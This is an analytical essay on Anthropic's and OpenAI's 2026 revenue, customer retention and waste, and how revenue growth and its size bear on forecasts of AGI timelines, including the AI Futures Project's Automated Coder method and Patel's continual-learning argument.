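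The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, found that 40% of them reported savings of less than 10%, and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". That is an odd conclusion, because a company that saves 8% of a large department's costs may have recovered its spending on AI several times over.

OnlyCFO calls AI the largest expense "at every company". That can't be literally true, since only 11,900 Anthropic customers spend more than $100,000. OnlyCFO argues that the expense would be fine if buyers' revenue or costs were improving to match, but isn't sure that most buyers are seeing this. Neither McKinsey nor PwC found anything to contradict it.

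Usage billing also allows waste. If a manager ranks programmers by how much they use AI, one of them can leave agents running overnight on jobs that nobody needs, and the seller still charges full price for the tokens. This revenue looks the same in Anthropic's accounts as revenue from useful work. But while a company may forget about 200 unused subscriptions at $20 a month for years, it is much less likely to overlook $1.7 billion, so the spending of the five largest customers is probably deliberate, whatever it is for.

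Start-ups that spend their investors' money are harder to dismiss. Suppose a start-up sells lawyers an assistant built on Claude for $100 a month and pays Anthropic $130 a month for each lawyer's use. Investors cover the difference, hoping that costs will fall. The lawyers think the assistant is worth $100, so $30 of Anthropic's $130 depends on investors continuing to cover the loss. We don't know how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on investors in this way. Most of its 11,900 large customers aren't on the Global 2000, so many could be start-ups.

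Anthropic estimates that one kind of doubtful revenue, from customers who were breaking its rules, made up 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint thinks this probably includes distillation by other AI developers, and OnlyCFO attributes most of it to distillation. Even if all of it were distillation, the effect on Anthropic's growth would be small, unless much more distillation goes undetected.

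If waste had been a large part of the total, revenue would probably have suffered once finance departments started looking for savings. Growth slowed that summer, but revenue still rose 47% in the third quarter. Some finance departments may have needed more than one quarter to find savings, though, and a company can cut waste in some departments while its total bill rises because it is rolling out AI to others.

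### Whether customers will keep spending

Anthropic's contracts do little to oblige customers to keep spending, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to recognize, according to Sacra. That was up from $10.8 billion three months earlier, but less than Anthropic took in during the third quarter alone.

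Several customers have shown how easy it is to switch AI suppliers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers. Cursor reduced its dependence on Claude by building its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Jan Karstens, an executive at an automation company, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed" when a government order led Anthropic to switch off its top models for everyone in the summer of 2026.

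ITPro also cites a poll with the opposite result. The automation company Zapier asked 500 US executives what would happen if their main AI supplier shut down the next day, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly. About 27% said they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all of their operations. That share is hard to believe and suggests that the executives were answering loosely.

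Even customers who need AI may not have to keep paying the same price for it. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, and with the same amount of use, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 also does a given task for 40% less than Opus 5 did. A customer who switches would have to give it two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

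Customers seem to have done roughly that. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, after the release of Opus 5.5. Zvi had expected the new model to bring a recovery. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, so some of October's gain may have come from people returning from holiday. One good month is limited evidence, but such a gain would be surprising if customers were giving up on AI.

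Customers do give up on particular models very quickly. Models released in the previous six months accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to OnlyCFO. It doubts that Anthropic's profit margins are comparable with those of ordinary software firms, which can sell the same product for years. Anthropic has to keep developing better models to keep its customers. OpenAI's sales were flat after the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, which suggests that a company that falls behind can stop growing.

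According to The Tribune, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could move to cheaper or open models if the best models' extra ability isn't worth the extra cost, and that it expects its run rate to grow more slowly over time. Companies put warnings like these in every prospectus, but Anthropic's growth will almost certainly slow. For retention to reach 900% again, customers who paid about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have to pay about $150 billion in the same quarter of 2027. Even 200% would be exceptional for a company of this size. Retention below 100% would mean that existing customers were spending less overall, although they could still be using more AI than ever if prices had fallen again.

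## The case for short timelines from revenue growth

Hardly anyone argues that a company with a run rate of $81 billion must be close to AGI. Forecasters who use revenue to argue for short timelines start from how fast it is growing, and their argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay for AI because it is useful to them, so revenue tracks usefulness.
2. AI becomes more useful mainly because the models become more capable.
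3. Revenue has multiplied every year since 2023, so it will probably keep growing fast for at least a few more years.
4. Revenue pays for the computing power that improves the next models, which then bring in more revenue.

If all four are true, AI companies will soon earn amounts that customers would pay only for AI that can do much of the world's work.

The fourth premise is the easiest to check. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57 cents for every dollar of revenue. Investors also pay for computing power, often before customers do, but they are more willing to when revenue is growing. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI.

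The second and third premises are harder to establish, and most of the objections concern them.

### Predicting the Automated Coder from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a method that turns these premises into a date for the Automated Coder, the point at which AI is worth more to the leading AI company than its human programmers. The method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability, which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group put the current score at 161, so the relationship is:

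revenue = current revenue × 10^((ECI − 161) / 15)

The forecaster first predicts how the ECI will rise, using the group's existing model of computing power and research. The formula converts each future score into annualized revenue for the leading model developer, excluding chip makers such as Nvidia. The forecaster then guesses what that company's annualized revenue will be when it first has an Automated Coder, and finds the date when projected revenue reaches that level.

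Suppose the guess is $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 15-fold from $65 billion at the end of July, which would take an 18-point rise in the ECI. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the Automated Coder would arrive in a little over 14 months.

Projecting revenue from the ECI instead of the calendar accounts for changes in the pace of AI progress. If data centre construction slowed and the ECI rose by only 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. If AI began to speed up AI research, revenue would grow faster. But past data can't show that the ECI drives revenue. The index has risen steadily, so time, or almost anything else that rose steadily over the same years, would fit the revenue data about as well.

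The group's median estimate of the current revenue growth rate is 5- to 7-fold a year rather than a continued tenfold, partly because it expects Anthropic's growth to slow soon. It also recognizes that revenue depends on more than capability, for example on the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each sale. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI.

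The tenfold figure describes Anthropic, which started from almost nothing, so it makes the group's assumption look more cautious than it is. The method is supposed to follow the leading developer, which by run rate was OpenAI until the spring of 2026. The leader's run rate rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, an average of 3.8-fold a year. It grew as fast as the group assumes only in 2026, when coding agents took off.

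The group gives revenue less weight than coding uplift, its name for how many times faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers currently work twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He extrapolates the uplift minus one, so that zero means no speed-up, and thinks it doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

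The authors prefer this method mainly because they have a better idea of the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Their full model puts it at 32-fold, and using that instead of Kokotajlo's 20 would delay his date by less than four months. Nobody has as good an idea of the revenue. If one forecaster guessed $300 billion and another $3 trillion, their dates would be 1.3 years apart at sixfold annual growth and 3.3 years apart at twofold growth.

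Uplift has the opposite weakness, because nobody knows its current value. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04- to 1.2-fold, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of fourfold in April 2026. Kokotajlo's calculation would give 33 months instead of 21 if it started from 1.2, and 13 months if it started from 4. Outsiders can at least check revenue's starting point against published accounts.

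Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons all gave him roughly the same date, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because he guessed the inputs for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may still have leaned towards its existing views. Its dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention.

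### Tripling until AI is as large as the world economy

You and Bye do a much simpler calculation, "very naively" in their words. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $105 billion in August 2026. Tripling every year is close to growing tenfold every two years, or a thousandfold in six, which would bring their combined run rate to about $105 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy.

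They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to show that growth will either slow within about six years or reshape the entire economy, and that each further year of tripling would leave one year fewer. The comparison with the world economy is also loose, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only final output, while much of AI companies' revenue comes from other businesses, which use AI to produce something else.

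A forecaster at the AI Futures Project had earlier used the same approach and got a date in the early 2030s. He considered it a decent proxy for AGI but trusted it less than the group's model. His colleague Eli Lifland was more sceptical. The date depends on whether one extrapolates OpenAI's revenue or Nvidia's, and start-ups usually grow more slowly as they get larger. Lifland pointed out that relying on past companies alone would imply that AGI never arrives, because no company's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy.

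Small differences in the growth rate change the date a lot. This table starts from Anthropic's $65 billion run rate. The first row uses a growth rate from Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), the median for seven US companies as their revenue rose from about $10 billion to $100 billion.

| Revenue growth each year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
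| 1.3-fold | 10.4 | 19.2 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 2.8 |

A forecaster who expects AGI when one company earns $10 trillion a year could therefore have short or long timelines depending only on whether revenue grows threefold or 1.3-fold.

No company grows at a constant rate for long, so a declining rate is more realistic. You and Bye describe a possible path in which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, then to the 20% to 30% of today's technology giants. On that path, the two companies' combined revenue would be $315 billion in August 2027, $630 billion in 2028 and $945 billion in 2029. At 25% a year after that, it would reach $10 trillion around 2040. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2028 and $10 trillion in 2030.

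The two paths reach $1 trillion about a year apart and $10 trillion about a decade apart, so a trillion dollars in revenue wouldn't by itself do much to show which path is right. It also wouldn't require AGI. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again.

### S-curves and the jump from coding

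The early part of an S-curve, before a product starts to run out of new buyers, looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Suppose a product reaches 1% of the people who will ever buy it, and then 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and 88% in the following years. Sales grow almost threefold in each of the first two years and 2.6-fold in the third. Someone who assumed from those three years that sales would triple in each of the next three would predict nearly six times as many buyers as will ever exist. Sales actually grow 2.1-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.2-fold. Three good years are therefore weak evidence about the next three, and the AI companies' record isn't much longer than that.

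The usual reply is that AI companies keep starting new curves as their models improve. Most companies find one product that sells and improve it gradually, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic went from chatbots to coding agents within three years. But two large curves are not many to extrapolate from, and You and Bye leave open how many more there will be.

A related objection is that the revenue growth from coding was a one-off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. If so, 2026 would be a bad year to extrapolate from.

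A forecaster can discount the whole surge and still reach much the same conclusion. If the two companies' combined run rate had grown in 2026 at the 3.1-fold pace of 2024, before coding agents took off, it would have been about $64 billion in August instead of $105 billion. If revenue then triples every year, starting from the lower figure delays every later milestone by only about five months.

The objection is much stronger if the surge hid slowing growth in products other than coding. Chatbot subscriptions might already have been levelling off, and total growth would then drop well below threefold once coding matured. There is little sign of this yet, since the slowdown of late 2026 only returned the companies to about their 2025 growth rate, but ruling it out would take several more quarters of data.

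### Revenue that doesn't come from better models

OpenAI has also started to sell advertising. According to Mills, it told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030. That would be 40-fold growth in four years, and it would depend largely on how many people use the free version of ChatGPT and how many ads they see. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's total revenue in 2030 could mistake growth in advertising for progress towards AGI.

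Advertising can't explain the growth so far, since $2.5 billion is only about 5% of OpenAI's run rate in late 2026. The allocation of computing power is a bigger problem for the years of revenue data that forecasters have already used. A company that has more customers than it can serve, and uses 30% of its chips to serve them, could double its revenue by raising that share to 60%. Its model would be no better, and with fewer chips left for research, the next model would probably arrive later, so faster revenue growth would be a reason to expect longer timelines.

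Revenue can also understate progress in capability. A company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, according to FutureSearch (2026). Price cuts can also hold revenue down while models improve. An Automated Coder in particular could transform an AI company's own research months before it affected sales, since the milestone concerns what the company does with its own programmers.

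It is therefore hard to know whether revenue overstates or understates capability in any given year. The AI Futures Project deals with this by assuming lower growth, which is reasonable but relies on judgment. It would be better to leave out advertising revenue and track what businesses spend on models and agents. Anthropic's accounts come close to showing this spending, but OpenAI hasn't published any accounts.

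### Bubbles and narrow products

Bouchard asks whether narrow AI could also make a lot of money, and thinks the growth is equally compatible with an investment bubble. Bouchard's more basic objection is that a trend isn't evidence about its own future unless someone can explain what causes it. For example, a car that is speeding up will not eventually exceed the speed of light. Similarly, if a sandwich chain's revenue kept growing 15% a year, it would outgrow the US economy in a little over 60 years, but nobody would take this as evidence that the chain was about to invent AGI.

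One reply is that a language model becomes more like AGI as it learns to do more kinds of paid work, whereas a sandwich doesn't become more like AGI as it sells better. The timescale also matters, because a sandwich chain could keep growing for decades before its trend implied anything strange, while in You and Bye's calculation AI companies have only six years.

Bouchard is right that the chart alone can't settle the matter, and people who already expect AGI soon are probably too quick to see the chart as confirmation. But the second and fourth premises do propose a cause, which is that better models bring in more revenue and that this revenue funds their successors. The dispute is therefore about AI rather than extrapolation, specifically whether better models will keep attracting new buyers.

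The objection from narrow products is strong at current revenue levels. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated what an AI company could earn if its products made all work that people can do remotely 10% more productive. It assumed that such work makes up about 20% of the roughly $110 trillion world economy and that the company keeps a tenth of the gain. Under those assumptions, a tool that is only a helpful assistant could earn $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $131 billion in late 2026, so their revenue doesn't yet require anything close to AGI.

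By the same calculation, the objection would weaken if AI companies earned $2.2 trillion. To earn that much while still keeping a tenth of the gain, they would need AI to make all that work twice as productive. An assistant limited to a few profitable tasks could hardly do that.

A bubble concerns what investors pay for AI companies and data centres, so share prices could collapse while customers carried on using Claude as before. But a collapse could still delay AGI by making the fourth premise false. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments for computing power, according to Understanding AI. Epoch AI, drawing on the economics writer Noah Smith, notes that several earlier technology booms turned to busts because the value came later than investors had expected. If investors lost patience with AI, companies would have less money for chips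 and their models would improve more slowly.

Investors don't appear to have expected Anthropic's revenue to keep growing at its recent rate. Its run rate grew about 300-fold in the three years to the spring of 2026, and Bouchard calculates that another three years of such growth would bring it to $9 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, far less than a company on course for that much revenue would be worth. According to a leaked document that Bouchard cites, Anthropic itself expected about $150 billion in revenue in 2029.

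### How earlier revenue forecasts fared

Anthropic's own forecasts were much too low. Early in 2025, it projected up to $3.7 billion in revenue for that year and up to $34.5 billion for 2027, The Information reported. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At its September run rate, its 2026 revenue would have passed the top projection for all of 2027 about a week into October.

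Its one-year forecasts were no better. In October 2025, according to Inc. Russia, it was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case. Its run rate reached $81 billion.

OpenAI has moved up its target date for reaching $100 billion in annual revenue. Internal documents from 2024 gave the date as 2029, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI’s Trillion Dollar Question*. By the third quarter of 2025, the company was projecting 2028. That November, Sam Altman hinted that it could happen in 2027, according to Ma (2025) in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*.

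Epoch AI looked for precedents for the 2028 projection and found none. The fastest US companies to go from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue were Tesla and Meta, which took seven years, while China's ByteDance took five. Epoch AI concluded from this history that OpenAI would "probably not" do it in three. A year later, OpenAI was ahead of that schedule. It had planned to grow its revenue 2.3-fold in 2026, from $13 billion to about $30 billion, but its quarterly figures and run rates suggest roughly $35 billion. Anthropic seems likely to go from under $10 billion in 2025 to over $100 billion in 2027.

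In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the leading AI company reaches annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 and $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI reached about $20 billion in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and Anthropic was well past $55 billion by the summer of 2026.

The scenario also speculates that the leading company could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario, worked out how OpenAI might do this in its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025). Consumer revenue grows to $14.5 billion and revenue from businesses to $17.4 billion. Revenue from AI agents grows 125-fold to $62.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total, as the agents take over jobs in customer service, software and research.

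This was a sketch of how the scenario could come true, though people sometimes cite it as FutureSearch's forecast. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) called $100 billion plausible but uncertain and expected the scenario's AI milestones to arrive much later. FutureSearch's actual forecast for OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027, in *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), had a median of $39 billion and an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed that median about ten months early. The median had included only $3.7 billion from agents and nothing from AI software engineers.

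Anthropic needs to grow only about 23% more to reach $100 billion by mid-2027. So the scenario's revenue figure, which looked extravagant in 2025, will probably be right or slightly low.

The best test is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, because many people answered the same question in advance. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores, revenue and public concern about AI for the end of 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). For revenue, they forecast the combined annualized total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

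Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, predicted revenue of $17 billion and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" the question.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold, so the outdated starting figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the miss. With the correct starting figure, the same multiple would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion.

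| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, three companies' run rate at end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, leading company's run rate at end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Anthropic's best case for 2027 revenue | $34.5 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026 |
| Anthropic's best case for its run rate in 2026 | $26 billion | $81 billion in October |
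| *AI 2027*, leading company's run rate in 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion in October |
| FutureSearch median, OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 | $39 billion | over $40 billion in August 2026 |
| Cotra's median, three companies' run rate in December 2026 | $110 billion | about $131 billion for two of them by late November |
| OpenAI management, its run rate at end of 2026 | $70 billion or more | about $50 billion in late November |

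The last row shows that forecasts can also be too high. FutureSearch's *OpenAI annualized run rate revenue mid 2027* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't specify whether its $70 billion was gross or net, but FutureSearch's own estimate of $63 billion to $68 billion for the end of the year also looks too high. In May, Bouchard offered to bet that Anthropic would not reach the $125 billion that its three-year trend implied for the end of 2026. For Bouchard to lose, Anthropic would have had to grow by 54% in the last two months of the year. People who extended the steepest trend appear to have been wrong in 2026, after those who expected growth to slow sharply were wrong in 2025.

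### Whether beating a forecast should shorten timelines

Epoch AI concludes from the 2025 survey that AI is perhaps an even bigger deal than the respondents thought. They probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, and revenue still grew faster than they predicted.

But respondents were mostly right about the models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. Respondents were too optimistic about one of the other three benchmarks and too pessimistic about two. They were mainly surprised by how much customers would pay for models that were about as good as forecast.

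This could mean that benchmarks had understated how useful the models were, which would be a reason to expect AGI sooner. It could also mean that limited AI is worth more than people had thought. In that case, companies will earn more before reaching AGI, and the forecaster should raise the revenue level he associates with AGI.

The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* fits the second explanation better. At the end of 2025, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but progress across all its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Coding benchmarks and the speed-up of AI research were behind. AI companies had therefore reached the scenario's revenue with less capable AI than *AI 2027* predicted they would need.

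Even a forecaster who fully accepts revenue as evidence about AGI timelines shouldn't change his predicted date much when revenue beats his forecast. Suppose he expects AGI when a company earns $1 trillion a year, and revenue turns out to be twice what he predicted. The milestone comes about five months sooner if revenue grows sixfold a year, or about eight months sooner if it grows threefold. If he also raises the milestone to $2 trillion, his date doesn't change. He would have a better reason for a large change if the surprise also convinced him that revenue would keep growing faster than he had expected, because each remaining doubling of revenue would then take less time.

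Extra revenue can also shorten timelines by paying for more computing power, whether or not revenue is a good measure of AI capability. A company that earns twice as much as planned can train larger models or run more experiments. How much time this saves depends on how quickly the company can get the chips.

A forecaster choosing between short and long timelines also has to ask which side expected the result. If short-timeline forecasters had predicted $30 billion for 2025 and long-timeline forecasters $10 billion, the outcome would have favoured the first group. But Epoch AI thinks usefulness, as measured by revenue, grew faster than either side had predicted, and respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. The AI Futures Project's timelines got longer during 2025, although revenue had beaten its forecast.

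## The case for long timelines from the size of revenue

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that December, Patel argued that AI models must be far less capable than human knowledge workers, because otherwise that revenue would be in the trillions.

He thinks an AI that could do everything a knowledge worker does would be easier to employ than a person, since it could read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that had found one good AI worker could copy it. Firms already pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so they would willingly spend trillions on such an AI. Because they spend a tiny fraction of that on AI now, he concludes that the models must lack the ability.

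The conclusion follows from the premises, but most short-timeline forecasters also accept it, because they expect AGI soon and don't claim it is already here. Patel needed a further claim to get long timelines, that the missing ability would take a long time to develop. He thought this ability was learning on the job, and that AI might need another five to ten years to do it as well as people.

### Learning on the job

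An AI company trains a model, then sells access to a version that no longer changes. The model can use a correction for the rest of a session, but the next session starts without it. The model lacks what researchers call continual learning, though users can get around this by having it keep notes.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel doubts that notes are enough. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries to play, writes down what she learned and hands her notes to the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well on her first attempt, because the experience has to accumulate in somebody's brain.

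In the December essay, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that each lab prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to build a new training process for every lab and every small task. A human assistant would learn the task after a few corrections.

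Patel also treats the AI companies' own spending as evidence. They pay for simulated workplaces in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This would be a waste of money if the companies expected models to learn new software by themselves soon. Patel accepts the objection that, for common tools, teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

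Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, while Dario Amodei suggested in August 2025 that it might be solved soon. Models might also manage without continual learning. Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that employers often say a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months. If a model could hold six months of work in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), it would have that experience without any change to the model itself.

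Patel still thinks models will have to learn on the job. He points out that they have improved much more slowly at using websites than at coding, although it is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. If he is right, AI companies may find it hard to repeat coding's revenue surge in jobs where practice is slow or expensive.

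### Four orders of magnitude, or three

Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too small by a factor of 10,000. That can't be right, because 10,000 times $30 billion is $300 trillion, about two and a half times the world economy in 2025, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. The factor would have been roughly correct two years earlier, when the two companies' run rate was about $2 billion.

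AI revenue can be compared with the value of knowledge work, which Anthropic's prospectus puts at more than $40 trillion for 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. This is an estimate of the work's economic value, which is presumably more than the wages paid for it, and not a sales forecast. Anthropic also has an obvious incentive to give a large number, since it is selling shares. In Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026), venture capitalist Alex Brunicki says the market for products that replace human work is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The prospectus describes the near-term opportunity more modestly, as making knowledge workers more productive.

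*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) directly estimates total wages for jobs that people can do from home. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

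| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Shortfall from $20 trillion in remote-work wages | Shortfall from $40 trillion in knowledge work |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (end of 2025) | 670-fold, or 2.8 orders of magnitude | 1,330-fold, or 3.1 orders |
| $105 billion (August 2026) | 190-fold, or 2.3 orders | 380-fold, or 2.6 orders |
| $131 billion (late November 2026) | 150-fold, or 2.2 orders | 305-fold, or 2.5 orders |

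Counting the rest of the industry narrows the gap a little. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative-AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, which is still only one two-hundredth of $40 trillion.

Patel's mistake doesn't weaken his argument much, because a thousandfold shortfall supports the same point as a ten-thousandfold one. The mistake matters more for estimating dates, because a further tenfold increase takes about two more years if revenue triples annually.

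### Whether very able AI would earn trillions

Firms might be willing to pay trillions of dollars for human-level AI but end up paying much less if AI companies compete on price. Suppose an AI could do the whole job of an accountant who earns $80,000 a year, and running it cost $4,000 a year. An AI company with no competitors could charge almost $80,000. If three companies sold equally good AI accountants, they would undercut one another until the price was close to $4,000.

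If the same were true of all $20 trillion of remote work, AI companies would earn about $1 trillion a year. If running each AI worker cost only $500, they would earn $125 billion, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. So in principle, today's revenue is compatible with AI that can do every remote job.

Patel himself has given reasons to expect low prices. In December 2025 he predicted that competition between AI companies would stay fierce. In August 2026 he added that customers could switch between models at no cost, though he expects continual learning to change this. A firm that changed supplier would then lose the equivalent of an employee with months of experience, so AI companies could charge much more. If so, revenue could jump once models can learn on the job, because they would be more useful and customers would be less likely to leave.

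But low prices don't explain most of the present gap. If any firm could replace an accountant for $500 a year, firms would have stopped hiring accountants, and that would be obvious however little the AI companies earned. Prices are also well above the cost of running the models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that computing power costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving customers.

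Customers get more from AI than they pay for it, at least in some cases. Dylan Patel thinks users capture most of the value, citing the trading firm Jane Street and Meta, which uses models to improve its advertising. But this would explain the whole 305-fold gap only if the average customer received $305 worth of work for every dollar spent. At the tenfold ratio Epoch AI assumed for tools that make workers more productive, $131 billion would buy about $1.3 trillion of work, or 3% of the $40 trillion. That would account for one of the missing 2.5 orders of magnitude.

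### Too few chips to sell trillions

A shortage of computing power explains more of it. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the same conversation that one gigawatt could run roughly a million AI workers, who would bring in $100 billion a year at $100,000 each. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and the companies have been using about 40% of their computing power to serve customers. At $100 billion per gigawatt, the two companies could have earned $160 billion a year by using 40% of 4 gigawatts to serve customers.

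On these numbers, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have earned trillions when Patel wrote his essay, even with human-level models. Such models could have brought in about five times the $30 billion the companies actually earned, far less than a thousand times.

The estimate of a million workers is very rough. Patel found $100 billion per gigawatt "surprisingly low" and said full AGI would earn many hundreds of billions. But Erdil's numbers lead to a similar estimate. He estimates that the human brain performs about a quadrillion operations a second, and by that measure all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equal to about 4 million brains. Most of those chips belonged to other companies or were used for other work.

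A long-timeline forecaster can reply that scarcity should push prices up. If there were only a few million human-level AI workers, firms would bid against one another until each worker cost nearly as much as a person. Total revenue would be small, but revenue per chip would be high. Companies that can't meet demand also have little reason to undercut each other, so short-timeline forecasters can't fully explain low revenue by both scarce supply and price competition.

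Revenue per chip is also a better test of Patel's argument than total revenue, because building more data centres doesn't automatically raise it. In April 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard Nvidia chip, which is roughly the world's average output per person. He found that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously. He expected no dramatic increase until AI had automated much of the economy.

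Dylan Patel's figures suggest that revenue per megawatt has since gone up a lot. He says that until about a year earlier, AI companies' sales didn't cover the cost of the computing power that served their customers, which would put revenue below $15 million per megawatt. By 2026 they were earning two or three times that. But he also says the latest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Revenue per unit of computation may therefore have changed much less, so Erdil's prediction could still be right.

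Taken at face value, $50 million per megawatt works out to $50,000 a year for each of Dwarkesh Patel's AI workers, already half of a $100,000 salary. Yet he said in the same conversation that models were far from able to automate a whole white-collar job, so his conversion probably sets the bar for human-level AI too low, as he suspected.

### Level and growth

None of this shows how long the remaining progress will take. The hypothetical freight company pays $50 a month for each clerk who uses its customs tool, and the clerk costs $5,000 a month. Judged by price, the tool does 1% of the job. Suppose the vendor then releases a version that remembers every correction and makes so few mistakes that nobody has to check its work. The company would no longer need the clerks and would pay up to $5,000 a month to replace each one. That one improvement would raise the tool's value 100-fold, and nobody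 could have told from the $50 price whether it was six months or twenty years away.

Low revenue is therefore evidence that something is missing, while revenue growth is evidence about how quickly AI companies have been supplying what was missing. A forecaster can accept both points. The disagreement is about whether the remaining progress will resemble the progress so far.

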